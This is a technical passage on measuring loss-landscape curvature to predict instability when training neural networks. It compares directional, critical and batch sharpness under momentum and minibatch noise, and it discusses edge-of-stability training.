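With momentum, Adam no longer steps along P⁻¹g. Write the actual step as −ηΔ, where Δ is whatever update the optimizer has computed. Kalra and colleagues define the directional sharpness as

ΔᵀHΔ / Δᵀg

On a quadratic, a step that starts downhill raises the loss exactly when the directional sharpness exceeds 2/η, whatever the optimizer. For gradient descent, Δ is g, so the directional sharpness is the curvature along the gradient. For Adam without momentum, it is the symmetric quotient above. Kalra and colleagues prove that the directional sharpness cannot exceed the sharpness for gradient descent, or the preconditioned sharpness for Adam without momentum. They note that the result is only approximate for optimizers with momentum.

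It can be a poor approximation. Once Δ includes momentum, the denominator is no longer a squared length, so the expression is not a Rayleigh quotient and nothing keeps it below the top eigenvalue. Consider a single parameter with curvature 20, a learning rate of 0.05 and averaged momentum with b = 0.9. The parameter is at 0.1, so the gradient is 2, but momentum from earlier, steeper ground makes the update 6. The directional sharpness is then

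6 × 20 × 6 / (6 × 2) = 60

which is three times the true sharpness and above 2/η = 40. The next step carries the parameter from 0.1 to −0.2 and quadruples the loss. Yet the run is in no danger, because the stability threshold with this momentum is 760. The parameter has simply rolled past the bottom and will settle.

Under momentum, the symmetric quotient along P⁻¹g is still a lower bound on the preconditioned sharpness, so if it exceeds 38/η (at b = 0.9), the run is unstable on the quadratic approximation. To predict whether the next step will raise the loss, a monitor needs the directional sharpness instead, although a value above 2/η does not prove that the run is unstable.

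Bai and colleagues also tried a quotient along Adam's actual update, and it crossed the threshold only after the spike had begun. They attribute this to the time the update takes to respond to a change in the gradient. Their quotient divides by the squared length of the update instead of by Δᵀg and again uses the non-symmetric matrix. Crossing its threshold is therefore not the condition for a rise in the loss, and the late crossing is not evidence against the directional sharpness.

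The ratio has two awkward cases. If the curvature along the update is negative, the quadratic never rises, so there is no limit on the learning rate. If momentum makes the update point uphill, Δᵀg is negative, and with positive curvature the directional sharpness is negative too. Any step would then raise the loss, but an alarm set at a positive threshold would not go off. Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024), in *Stepping on the Edge*, handle both cases with a learning-rate rule that takes the absolute value of the curvature and sets the learning rate to zero when the update points uphill.

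The main part of that rule sets the learning rate to 2 divided by the directional sharpness, which on a quadratic gives the largest step that does not raise the loss. Roulet and colleagues compared it with more cautious rules, including one that takes a step half as long, which gives the greatest immediate reduction in the quadratic. In full-batch training, the cautious rules did badly in the long run. They kept the product of learning rate and sharpness just below 2, but the sharpness kept rising and the learning rate fell by three orders of magnitude. With the longer steps, the sharpness did not rise, and training did better than with the best constant learning rate. So an automatic system that cuts the learning rate after each high reading may end up with a sharper loss and ever smaller steps.

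Researchers proposed measuring curvature along the optimizer's step before they used it to predict spikes. Lee and Jang introduced "interaction-aware sharpness" in 2023, and *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) credits them with describing how oscillations begin in minibatch training. The paper lists their measure alongside batch sharpness, the average curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient.

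### Finding the limit by trial

Directional sharpness still needs a Hessian-vector product, which is awkward to compute with the software for training large language models. Critical sharpness avoids this by trying different learning rates. Kalra and colleagues define the critical learning rate as the smallest one at which the next step would raise the loss, and the critical sharpness as 2 divided by that rate. If the loss is quadratic, the update points downhill, and the curvature along the update is positive, critical sharpness equals directional sharpness.

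Each trial moves the parameters along the fixed update Δ and computes the loss there, which takes one forward pass and no gradient. The search has two phases:

1. **Doubling or halving.** Start from the previous estimate of the critical learning rate. If the loss at that step size is lower than the current loss, double the step size until the loss is higher. If it is higher, halve the step size until the loss is lower. The critical learning rate now lies between two values, one twice the other.
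2. **Bisection.** Try the midpoint and keep the half that contains the crossing. Stop when the two ends differ by less than a sixteenth, and take their average.

At step 10 in the earlier table, the gradient-direction curvature is 3.589, so the critical learning rate is 0.557. Starting from a guess of 0.4, the search finds that the loss falls at 0.4 and rises at 0.8. It then tries 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.575, and stops with the answer between 0.55 and 0.575. Their average, 0.5625, gives a critical sharpness of 3.56 after six forward passes. Kalra and colleagues report that five or six passes are typical once the first search has found a good starting value.

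A common rule of thumb is that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass. Six forward passes then take about as long as two gradient computations, or one Hessian-vector product, so the search saves little time. Its advantage is that it works with fused attention kernels and sharded models, and Kalra and colleagues could apply it to OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters.

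Checking whether the next step will raise the loss takes a single forward pass at the learning rate in use. The full search also gives the margin between that learning rate and the critical one. In this example, the critical learning rate is five times the actual rate at step 10 and has fallen just below it by step 17. A shrinking margin can serve as a warning before the loss rises, although here most of the shrinking happens in the last few steps.

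The search is slowest when the curvature changes suddenly. Kalra and colleagues note that a large instability may require more doublings or halvings than usual, and they cap the number at 40. If momentum points uphill, every small step raises the loss and the critical learning rate is zero, so the search halves until it reaches the cap. If doubling jumps over a narrow bump in the loss, the search returns a later crossing and the curvature estimate is too low.

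Critical sharpness is also no longer guaranteed to stay at or below the sharpness, even for plain gradient descent. In the example where the curvature along a step rises from 190 to 250, the loss goes up at a learning rate of 0.01, so the critical sharpness is above 200, while the sharpness at the starting point may be only 190. The trial correctly shows that the step raises the loss, but it does not give a lower bound on the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at that point.

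### How the readings compare in training

Kalra and colleagues compared sharpness, directional sharpness and critical sharpness in four-layer networks trained to classify small photographs at a learning rate of 0.03. Directional and critical sharpness stayed close throughout, so the quadratic approximation was accurate along the update.

Their relation to the sharpness depended on the batch size. With full-batch training, the sharpness climbed steadily to the threshold, while the other two stayed almost flat and then jumped to it. This pattern, expected from the two-eigenvalue example, gives less early warning than a steady climb. With minibatches of 500 or 5,000 images, all three rose gradually from the start. After the crossing, the sharpness oscillated above the threshold, while the other two stayed closer to it.

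Early in training, the critical sharpness can be far below the true sharpness. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier work by Kalra and Barkeshli in which the critical learning rate reached 40 divided by the sharpness while the sharpness was falling, so the critical sharpness was a twentieth of the true value. The newer experiments show that a similarly large gap can arise while the sharpness is rising, because the update has large components along directions of lower curvature.

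Kalra and colleagues then trained the GPT-style model with about 100 million parameters at three learning rates, each of which rose during a warmup, stayed constant and then decayed. The preconditioned sharpness fell during the warmup, stayed at the AdamW threshold while the learning rate was constant, and rose again as the learning rate decayed and the threshold went up. The directional and critical sharpness followed the same pattern but oscillated below the threshold in the constant phase. The team attributes this gap to directions of lower curvature in the update. Momentum may also contribute. In a pure oscillation along one direction at b = 0.9, averaging shrinks the update by a factor of 19, which makes the directional sharpness a nineteenth of the preconditioned sharpness. An alarm on directional or critical sharpness should therefore use 2/η, even when the threshold for preconditioned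 sharpness is 38/η.

These experiments support using critical sharpness to follow the trend of the curvature in a large model. Kalra and colleagues did not test it as a warning, since they did not measure how often it crosses a threshold before a loss spike or how many steps ahead it does so.

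## Minibatches: when the estimate stops being a lower bound

A Rayleigh quotient is a lower bound on the sharpness only if the Hessian-vector product uses the full-batch loss. This is impractical for a large language model. For example, a single product over all 15.1 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pre-training data would take about twice as long as the pre-training. A monitor therefore uses a minibatch, and its reading can exceed the sharpness. How often and by how much it does so depends mainly on whether the monitor used the same minibatch to choose the direction v.

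### A direction chosen independently

If a minibatch is a random sample of the data, the Hessian H′ of the loss on that minibatch averages to the full-batch Hessian H. For a fixed unit vector v, the estimate vᵀH′v therefore averages to the true Rayleigh quotient vᵀHv, which is at most the sharpness. The lower bound holds on average, but a single estimate can exceed the sharpness by chance.

Suppose the true quotient along v is 190, the stability threshold is 200, and the minibatch readings follow a bell curve centered on the true value with a standard deviation of 20. The threshold is half a standard deviation above the mean, so about 31 percent of readings falsely exceed it. Averaging the readings from 16 independent minibatches reduces the standard deviation to 5, and only about 2 percent of these averages exceed the threshold.

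| Minibatches averaged | Standard deviation | False crossings | At least one in 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 31% | nearly certain |
| 4 | 10 | 16% | nearly certain |
| 16 | 5 | 2.3% | 90% |
| 64 | 2.5 | 0.003% | 0.3% |

The last column matters for a monitor that checks thousands of times during a run. Even an error rate of about 2 percent per check gives a false alarm every 44 checks on average.

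Noise also causes missed alarms. If the true quotient is 210, 31 percent of single readings fall below 200. Averaging readings reduces both false and missed alarms, whereas requiring several high readings in a row reduces false alarms but increases missed ones. The "sustained" predictor of Bai and colleagues takes the lowest of three consecutive readings. With independent noise of this size, it would exceed 200 only 3 percent of the time at a true quotient of 190, but only 33 percent of the time at 210.

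Using 16 minibatches takes 16 products, which is about as much computation as one product on a minibatch 16 times larger. A running average over the last 16 training steps avoids the extra products but reacts late. If the curvature along v jumps from 190 to 230, the average takes four or five steps to pass 200.

### A direction fitted to the same minibatch

Power iteration and Lanczos turn v toward the sharpest direction of whatever Hessian they multiply it by. If every product uses the same minibatch, they estimate the top eigenvalue of H′, which is on average at least as large as the sharpness. To see why, let u₁ be the top eigenvector of the full-batch Hessian H. The top eigenvalue of H′ is at least the curvature of H′ along any direction, including u₁. Averaged over minibatches, the curvature of H′ along u₁ is u₁ᵀHu₁, which is the sharpness.

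This is a case of Jensen's inequality, since the largest eigenvalue is a convex function of the matrix. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) use it in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* to compare minibatches of different sizes. They say that the two sides are equal only if all the matrices are identical, but the sides are also equal if the matrices merely share a top eigenvector. The overshoot occurs because the sharpest direction differs between minibatches.

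A dataset of two examples shows the effect. Suppose the Hessian of the first example's loss is diagonal with entries 400 and 0, and the second's is diagonal with entries 0 and 400. The full-batch Hessian is their average, which has a curvature of 200 in every direction. A search on either example alone finds a curvature of 400, twice the full-batch sharpness.

An unfinished search makes the reading too low, as in the full-batch case, and this can partly cancel the upward error from the minibatch. If a monitor computes only a few products on one small minibatch, its reading doesn't show which error is larger.

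### How large the overshoot is

Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, estimated the overshoot with random-matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries. They treat H′ as the full-batch Hessian plus a matrix of noise. On its own, the noise would have eigenvalues spread between −2s and 2s, where

s = σ√(n/B)

Here n is the number of parameters, B is the number of examples in the minibatch, and σ² is the average variance of a Hessian entry from one example to the next. (If the minibatch is a sizable share of a dataset of N examples, B/(1 − B/N) takes the place of B.) The top eigenvalue of H′ is then

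λ₁ + s²/λ₁ if the sharpness λ₁ is greater than s, and 2s otherwise

Doubling the batch size halves the overshoot when the sharpness is well above the noise. If the sharpness is below s, the reading depends only on the noise.

The formula describes the limit in which the numbers of parameters, minibatch examples and training examples all go to infinity while n/B stays finite. It assumes that the examples are independent, that the noise entries depend only weakly on one another, and that their average variance is about the same in every row. A network whose layers differ greatly in curvature could break the last assumption. The full-batch Hessian must also have low rank, meaning only a small share of directions have any curvature.

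Granziol and colleagues tested the formula on an image classifier with 15 million parameters and 45,000 training images. At several points in training, they averaged the top eigenvalues of ten minibatches of 128 images each. The average was well above the full-batch value late in training, and the prediction was within one standard deviation of the average. This is a loose test because the eigenvalues varied so much between minibatches. The theory also allows corrections of about 30 percent at this batch size.

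The variance of the Hessian entries also grew sharply after the learning rate began to fall late in training, and the overshoot grew with it. A monitor that subtracts a fixed correction measured early in the run would therefore read too high later.

Andreyev and Beneventano measured the dependence on batch size more directly. They held the parameters of small image classifiers fixed and compared the average top eigenvalue of the minibatch Hessians with that of the full-batch Hessian. The gap shrank roughly in proportion to 1/B, both at the start and end of training.

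### Fitting on one minibatch, reading on another

Using one minibatch to find v and a second, independent one to compute the Rayleigh quotient removes the overshoot. Since the second minibatch had no influence on v, the estimate averages to vᵀHv, which cannot exceed the sharpness. This takes one extra Hessian-vector product.

A monitor with a warm start, like that of Ramasinghe and colleagues, can get such a reading without the extra product. Its starting direction comes from earlier minibatches, so if the new minibatch is independent of those, the first reading at each training step is an unbiased estimate of vᵀHv. Later readings are biased because the search has begun to turn v toward the new minibatch's own sharp directions. The monitor can report the first reading, or draw a new minibatch for every product so that no reading uses a minibatch that has already influenced v.

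Splitting the data does not repair the direction itself. Noise in the first minibatch pulls v away from the true top eigenvector, so the independent reading is too low. The random-matrix formula shows by how much. If the sharpness rises slightly, the top eigenvalue of H′ rises by cos²a times as much, where a is the angle between v and u₁. Differentiating the formula gives cos²a = 1 − s²/λ₁². If v barely overlaps with the other sharp directions of the full-batch Hessian, the independent reading averages

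λ₁cos²a = λ₁ − s²/λ₁

It is therefore as far below the sharpness as the fitted reading is above it. The next table uses a sharpness of 190 and a noise level s of 95 at a batch size of 128.

| Batch size | Average reading on the same minibatch | Average reading on an independent minibatch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 760 | about 0 |
| 32 | 380 | about 0 |
| 128 | 237.5 | 142.5 |
| 512 | 201.9 | 178.1 |
| 2,048 | 193.0 | 187.0 |

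With a batch size of 128 and an alarm threshold of 200, the fitted reading triggers the alarm on average when the sharpness reaches only 131, while the independent reading does not trigger it until the sharpness reaches 238. Splitting the data replaces false alarms with late ones, and only more data reduces both.

If the search on the first minibatch converges, the two readings bracket the sharpness, since the fitted reading is on average at least the sharpness and the independent reading is on average at most equal to it. This holds even if the random-matrix assumptions fail. The fitted reading therefore provides the upper bound needed to certify that a learning rate is safe, though only on average and only for the full-batch loss.

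### The curvature that limits minibatch training

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes each step on a different minibatch and never uses the full-batch Hessian. It can diverge even when the full-batch sharpness is well below 2/η.

Suppose the losses of the two examples with Hessian entries (400, 0) and (0, 400) both have their minimum at the origin. With a learning rate of 0.008, the stability threshold is 250. The full-batch sharpness is 200, so full-batch gradient descent is stable. Each step multiplies both coordinates by 1 − 0.008 × 200 = −0.6.

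SGD instead draws one example at each step. The first example multiplies the first coordinate by 1 − 0.008 × 400 = −2.2 and leaves the second unchanged. The second example does the reverse. After ten steps with five draws of each, both coordinates are about 52 times their starting size, and the loss is about 2,700 times its starting value. The average multiplier for each coordinate is still (−2.2 + 1)/2 = −0.6, the same as for gradient descent. The average position over all possible runs therefore converges to the minimum, even though nearly every run diverges.

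A full-batch monitor gives no warning here, even if its estimate is perfect. Splitting the data doesn't help, because the independent reading again averages 200. The fitted reading of 400 overestimates the sharpness, but it correctly shows that this run is unstable.

Andreyev and Beneventano propose to measure batch sharpness instead. With g′ for the gradient of a minibatch's loss, it is

average of g′ᵀH′g′ / average of g′ᵀg′

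where both averages run over minibatches. It is the curvature of each minibatch's loss along that minibatch's own gradient, weighted by squared gradient length. In the example it is 400, which implies that SGD is stable only at learning rates below 2/400 = 0.005. That is exactly right, because above 0.005 the multiplier is larger than 1 in size.

The minibatch Hessian is essential to the definition. Lee and Jang's interaction-aware sharpness also uses minibatch gradients, but it combines them with the full-batch Hessian, so it can never exceed the full-batch sharpness. In this example it is 200.

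The weighting also matters. In an example adapted from Andreyev and Beneventano, two training examples have curvatures of 250 and −50 along one direction, and the learning rate is 0.01. The average curvature is 100, so gradient descent reaches the minimum in a single step. SGD multiplies the error by −1.5 with one example and by 1.5 with the other, so the error grows by half at every step whichever example it draws. The plain average is below the threshold of 200, but the weighted average is 238 because the sharper example has a gradient five times as long.

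### What a batch sharpness above 2/η proves

The second-order expansion of the loss explains the 2/η threshold. On quadratic losses, an SGD step raises the loss on its own minibatch, on average, exactly when batch sharpness exceeds 2/η. This condition does not determine whether the full-batch loss rises, because the next step uses a different minibatch.

Andreyev and Beneventano state a theorem that goes further. It says that if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than a constant times η, the average squared gradient grows exponentially, even when the full-batch sharpness is below 2/η. A model with one parameter contradicts the theorem as stated. Let two examples share a minimum and have curvatures of 300 and 100, and let the learning rate be 0.0075. The threshold is about 267, and batch sharpness is

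(300³ + 100³) / (300² + 100²) = 280

SGD converges here, even though the theorem implies that it should be unstable. The two examples multiply the error by −1.25 and 0.25, so one step on each shrinks the error to less than a third of its size. The average squared error falls by 19 percent per step. The theorem's margin doesn't explain the discrepancy. Making both curvatures a thousand times larger and the learning rate a thousand times smaller leaves the multipliers unchanged, but the excess over the threshold grows while the margin shrinks.

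In this model, the average squared error grows only when the average squared curvature divided by the average curvature exceeds 2/η. That ratio is 250, so the error does not grow at learning rates up to 0.008, but a batch sharpness alarm would trigger at about 0.0071. High batch sharpness therefore does not prove instability the way a full-batch Rayleigh quotient above 2/η does for gradient descent on a quadratic.

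Batch sharpness can also give little advance warning. When the minibatch is the whole dataset, batch sharpness equals the gradient-direction curvature, which stays low until the gradient has turned toward the unstable direction.

### Where batch sharpness settles in training

The experiments support batch sharpness more strongly than the theorem does. Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on subsets of the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Batch sharpness rose during training and then hovered around 2/η at every batch size and learning rate they report, a regime they call the edge of stochastic stability. Full-batch sharpness leveled off below 2/η and settled lower with smaller minibatches. Above a certain batch size, which depended on the network and the data, full-batch sharpness came close to 2/η and training resembled gradient descent.

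The top eigenvalue of the minibatch Hessian ended up averaging between 2/η and 4/η, depending on the batch size, because the steps rarely line up with the sharpest direction. An alarm set at 2/η on the fitted reading would therefore have gone off for long stretches of ordinary training.

To check that batch sharpness was limiting the runs, Andreyev and Beneventano raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size partway through training. Either change caused a catapult, a sudden jump in loss and curvature that moves the parameters to a different region. Batch sharpness then settled at the threshold for the new settings. The full-batch sharpness had been below both the old and new thresholds, so a full-batch monitor would have given no warning. The change in batch size is especially good evidence because it doesn't alter the full-batch loss or its Hessian.

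Cutting the learning rate or increasing the batch size was harmless. Progressive sharpening (the tendency of sharpness to rise until something stops it) then resumed. The full-batch sharpness rose too, but it ended lower than it would have with the smaller learning rate throughout. Its final level also depended on the size of the dataset and the scale of the initial weights, so no threshold for full-batch sharpness based only on the learning rate and batch size can be right for every run.

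Catapults also happened without any change in settings. Andreyev and Beneventano attribute them to chance sequences of unusually sharp minibatches, which make the steps overshoot while the average sharpness is still near 2/η. A monitor that averages over past minibatches can show that a run is close enough to the threshold for this to happen, but not when the next such sequence will come.

### Oscillation caused by noise alone

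SGD with a constant learning rate η keeps moving even in a stable run. Suppose two examples have losses ½(x − 1)² and ½(x + 1)². The curvature is 1 everywhere and the full-batch minimum is at 0, but each step uses one example and pulls x toward 1 or −1. The average of x² settles at η/(2 − η), so the root-mean-square distance from the minimum is 0.58 at a learning rate of 0.5 and 1.73 at 1.5. The swings grow with the learning rate but stay bounded as long as it is below 2.

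In some curvature measures, this noise can look like instability. One of them, the gradient-noise interaction, has the same numerator as interaction-aware sharpness but divides by the squared length of the full-batch gradient. In this example, at a learning rate of 0.5, the average numerator is 4/3 and the average denominator is 1/3. Their ratio is 4, which equals 2/η, although the curvature is 1. Batch sharpness is 1, which correctly indicates that the run is stable.

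The same thing happens in networks. Andreyev and Beneventano altered 32,000 CIFAR-10 images so that the ten classes were easy to separate and the sharpness barely rose during training. The gradient-noise interaction still settled at 2/η. When they lowered and then raised the learning rate, it moved to the new value of 2/η each time, while the full-batch sharpness did not change. This ratio is useless as a warning of instability because it reaches 2/η in any run that has begun to oscillate.

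Raising the learning rate somewhat distinguishes the two kinds of oscillation. If noise drives the oscillation, the swings get larger and settle again, but if curvature drives it, the increase causes a catapult. In these experiments, catapults followed only when batch sharpness had already reached 2/η. The test works well for research, but few engineers would use it on an expensive run because it could cause a loss spike.

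### Why the full-batch sharpness stays lower

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* offers an explanation for the gap between the full-batch sharpness and 2/η. Let x be the displacement along the top eigenvector and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Near the threshold, one step gives

new x = −(1 + ηy)x − ηz

where z is the gradient noise along that eigenvector. Two forces act on the sharpness. Progressive sharpening raises it at a rate α, while large swings lower it at a rate ½βx², an effect called self-stabilization. The two balance when the average of x² is 2α/β.

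In full-batch training there is no noise, so the swings keep a constant size only if y is zero and the sharpness is exactly 2/η. With minibatches, the noise adds to the swings at every step. They stay the same size only if the multiplier shrinks them between kicks, and so y must be negative. If ν is the variance of z and ηy is small, the sharpness settles at about

2/η − ηβν/(4α)

The noise variance ν is proportional to 1/B, so the gap should be too. The paper tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at a learning rate of 0.01, where 2/η is 200. In a fully connected network, the sharpness settled at 207.8 with full-batch training, 207.4 with minibatches of 1,000 and 190.8 with minibatches of 50. Across five batch sizes, the gap to the full-batch value shrank as B to the power −1.27, somewhat faster than the predicted power of −1.

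This supports the trend in the formula more than its exact size. The predicted size is sensitive to the measured value of α, so the paper scaled the predicted gap to match the measurement at a batch size of 50 and compared predictions with measurements only at the other batch sizes. The formula also fails for large gaps. A convolutional network with minibatches of 50 settled at about 131, which makes ηy about −0.69. At that value, the derivation replaces (1 + ηy)², which is 0.10, with 1 + 2ηy, which is −0.38.

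Andreyev and Beneventano's results point to a different cause, noise in the Hessian as well as the gradient. They added random noise to full-batch gradient descent and compared it with SGD on minibatches of 16. SGD held the sharpness below 2/η, but full-batch descent with Gaussian noise added to the gradient did not. Only randomly reweighting the training examples, which changes the Hessian along with the gradient, had the same effect as SGD. The experiments in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* can't separate the two kinds of noise, because a smaller minibatch increases both. Andreyev and Beneventano also found no single power law relating the gap to the batch size. Part of the disagreement over the power law may come from the reference point, since one paper measures the gap from the full-batch plateau and the other from 2/η.

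A monitor could in principle lower its alarm threshold for full-batch sharpness by the predicted gap. But α and β depend on how sharpness changes as the parameters move, which involves third derivatives of the loss, and they are harder to measure than batch sharpness.

### Momentum with minibatches

In full-batch training, the usual form of momentum raises the stability threshold. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* that it lowers the threshold when minibatches are small. They trained image classifiers with unaveraged momentum. The next table gives the levels at which batch sharpness settled, with values for b = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.01.

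| Method | Small minibatches | Large minibatches |
|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 2/η = 200 | 2/η = 200 |
| Momentum | 2(1 − b)/η = 20 | 2(1 + b)/η = 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | 2(1 − b)/η = 20 | 2(1 + b)/((1 + 2b)η) = 136 |

With ordinary momentum, an alarm threshold set for the wrong batch size would be off by a factor of 19. For a training set of 8,000 images, small batches were those of 16 images or fewer. Between the two extremes, the level rose gradually over a wide range of batch sizes, including those used in much of ordinary CIFAR-10 training. With Nesterov momentum, the level reached its upper value at a batch size almost ten times smaller than with ordinary momentum.

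In full-batch training near the threshold, successive gradients alternate in sign and largely cancel in the momentum, but the fluctuations from small minibatches do not. Momentum carries each gradient into later steps and in effect multiplies the learning rate by 1/(1 − b), where b is the momentum coefficient. This factor is 10 at b = 0.9.

For a single parameter, Andreyev and colleagues derive the largest stable learning rate for any amount of noise:

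1/η = c/(2(1 + b)) + V/(2c(1 − b))

where c is the average curvature and V is its variance between minibatches. Take the earlier examples with curvatures of 300 and 100, so that c is 200 and V is 10,000. Without momentum, the limit for SGD on single examples is 0.008. Momentum of 0.9 lowers it to 0.0033, although in full-batch training the same momentum raises the limit from 0.01 to 0.019. Minibatches of 16 examples, drawn independently, reduce V to 625. The limit is then 0.0098 without momentum and 0.0147 with it, so momentum again allows a larger learning rate.

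With averaged momentum, the thresholds are higher by a factor of 1/(1 − b). At b = 0.9 they become 2/η for small minibatches and 38/η for large ones, so averaged momentum gives no extra stability when noise dominates. AdamW uses the averaged form. If its preconditioned sharpness follows the same pattern, the full 38/η applies only when the minibatches are large. The GPT-style model of Kalra and colleagues reached its AdamW threshold with about a million tokens per step, which suggests that this batch size was large enough for that model.

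Changes partway through training again caused catapults. In a run with a batch size of 16, Andreyev and colleagues raised the momentum from 0.9 to 0.95, raised the learning rate from 0.004 to 0.0067, or reduced the batch size. Each change made the loss spike, and batch sharpness then settled at its new level.

They suggest monitoring batch sharpness in practice, but they have no proof that it determines stability with momentum. They define it as the average of each minibatch's Rayleigh quotient, without weighting by gradient length. In the example with curvatures of 250 and −50, this average misses the instability. Their tests, like those of Andreyev and Beneventano, use small image classifiers and don't cover Adam or language models.

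### Which error each measurement makes

The two-example case, with its full-batch sharpness of 200 and its threshold of 250, separates errors about the sharpness from errors about the run.

| Measurement | Reading | As an estimate of full-batch sharpness | As a warning for SGD with small minibatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch Rayleigh quotient | 200 | Never too high | Misses instability |
| Direction fitted and read on one minibatch | 400 | Too high on average if the search converges | Sounds too early in many healthy runs |
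| Direction fitted on one minibatch, read on another | 400 or 0, average 200 | Too low on average, with noisy readings | Misses instability |
| Batch sharpness | 400 | Not a bound in either direction | Closest to the observed threshold, but can give false alarms |

Measuring on more examples always makes an estimate of full-batch sharpness more accurate. The true value of batch sharpness, however, depends on the batch size used in training. In the two-example case, it is 400 for minibatches of one and 200 for the whole dataset. A monitor that saves computation by measuring batch sharpness on a small part of each training minibatch will therefore usually overestimate it.

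Measuring the quotient properly takes a Hessian-vector product on a whole training minibatch, which is 34 million tokens for K2-Horizon. Each minibatch supplies only one term of each average, so the monitor has to keep separate running averages of g′ᵀH′g′ and g′ᵀg′, which delays its readings.

To decide whether to watch full-batch or minibatch curvature, an engineer can draw two independent minibatches of the size used in training, find the sharpest direction on the first, and measure the curvature along that direction on both. If the two values are close, a training minibatch is a good substitute for the full dataset along that direction, and the full-batch threshold is a reasonable guide. If the first value is much higher, the full-batch sharpness may look safe while SGD is already unstable.

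## Non-quadratic losses: what follows when the threshold is crossed

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent will diverge if the sharpness is above 2/η. The curvature of a network's loss varies from point to point, so a step can increase or decrease the sharpness. The loss can therefore rise even after the sharpness was measured below 2/η, and the network can keep learning after the sharpness exceeds that threshold.

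### One point and a whole step

The loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which Farid used to show how a loss spike can end, also shows how an exact sharpness measurement can mislead. At w₁ = 1.945 and w₂ = 0.425, the sharpness is 3.90, below the threshold of 4 for a learning rate of 0.5. The next step still raises the loss, from 0.0150 to 0.0156, because the sharpness increases along the step, reaching 4.38 at its end.

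Bai and colleagues prove what it takes to rule this out. Let λ̄ be the highest sharpness anywhere on the straight line from the current parameters to the end of the gradient step. If η is below 2/λ̄, then

loss after the step ≤ loss before the step − η(1 − ηλ̄/2) × (length of the gradient)²

so the loss must fall. In the example λ̄ is 4.38, and 2/λ̄ is 0.457, so the guarantee does not cover a learning rate of 0.5. At 0.45 the step is shorter, λ̄ is 4.32 and 2/λ̄ is 0.463, so the loss is certain to fall.

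A Rayleigh quotient at the starting point cannot supply λ̄, because the guarantee requires an upper bound on the sharpness at every point of the line. Even the certificate built from 28 Hessian-vector products holds only at the point where they were computed. Extending it along the step would require a bound M on how much the Hessian can change per unit of distance. Then λ̄ would be at most the starting sharpness plus M times the length of the step. But M is a bound on third derivatives, which is harder to get than the sharpness.

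### Training at the edge of stability

The sharpness rises as long as it is below 2/η. Cohen and colleagues named this progressive sharpening but did not know why it happens. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η, it hovers at or just above that value, and the loss goes up and down from step to step but still falls over longer stretches. This regime is called the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues found it in fully connected and convolutional networks, with and without batch normalization, and in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text.

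The learning rate limits the sharpness. In one run, when the learning rate was cut from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000, the sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only at the new threshold.

Lowering the learning rate until the alarm stops can make training much slower. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image classifier with batch normalization, using steps small enough to stay stable throughout, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay stable throughout, ordinary gradient descent would need a learning rate below 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. That is about fifty times the 329 steps that training took at a learning rate of 0.16, where the threshold is only 12.5. Cohen and colleagues also tried resetting the learning rate at every step to 1 divided by the current sharpness, a textbook rule that keeps the loss falling. A fixed learning rate, equal to 1 divided by the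 initial sharpness, performed much better.

Successful runs spend most of their time with curvature above 2/η, so even an accurate reading above that threshold is almost useless to an engineer as a warning of instability.

In this regime, it is better to set the alarm a margin above the threshold than to rely on an underestimate to prevent false alarms. If the sharpness hovers 1 percent above the threshold during healthy training and the Rayleigh quotient is 5 percent too low, the alarm won't go off, but nobody knows the size of the error in a live run. Farid trained a small transformer at the edge of stability and found several eigenvalues 5 to 14 percent above 2/η. These top eigenvalues changed places at every step, and he warns that this can make power iteration underestimate the sharpness.

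Some networks never reach the 2/η threshold. In *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2025) trained fully connected networks with large initial weights until the loss fell below 0.00001, and the sharpness stayed below the threshold throughout. Cohen and colleagues found that progressive sharpening is also weaker in wide networks and on easy tasks. When they trained classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, which language models use, the sharpness typically dropped at the end of training.

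### Self-stabilization

Without the non-quadratic part of the loss, a run at the edge of stability would diverge. Cohen and colleagues checked this by switching from the real loss to its quadratic approximation partway through training, and gradient descent quickly diverged. Islamov and colleagues repeated the test for optimizers that measure length differently, such as relatives of Muon. These runs went through a phase before reaching the edge, absent in plain gradient descent, when the parameters already oscillated but did not yet diverge on the quadratic approximation.

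Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain how training avoids diverging. Let x be the displacement from the valley floor along the top eigenvector, and let S be the sharpness. Oscillating across the valley adds about ½Sx² to the loss. This added loss is smaller where S is lower, so the gradient gains a term, ½x²∇S, that points in the direction in which sharpness rises fastest. This is the third-derivative term in the gradient's Taylor expansion. Gradient descent subtracts it, which reduces the sharpness.

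Without the gradient noise, the equations used above for minibatch training describe a four-stage cycle. As before, y is the sharpness minus 2/η and α is the strength of progressive sharpening; β is the squared length of ∇S.

1. **Sharpening.** While x is small, y rises by ηα per step.
2. **Blowup.** Once y is positive, each step multiplies x by −(1 + ηy), so the swings grow.
3. **Self-stabilization.** The change in y per step is η(α − ½βx²). It turns negative when the swing exceeds √(2α/β), and the sharpness begins to fall.
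4. **Return.** When y drops below zero, the swings shrink and the cycle starts again.

In these equations, faster sharpening also leads to a higher peak in sharpness and wider swings. For example, suppose the learning rate is 0.01, the threshold is 200, and the swing at the crossing is a thousandth of √(2α/β). If the sharpness rises by 0.01 per step, it peaks at about 203.6, some 370 steps after the crossing. If it rises by 1 per step, it peaks at about 238 after only 40 steps. With the same β, the swings in the fast case are about ten times as wide and add about a hundred times as much loss. In both cases the swing keeps growing after the sharpness has peaked, to about four times √(2α/β), so the loss peaks when the sharpness reading is already falling.

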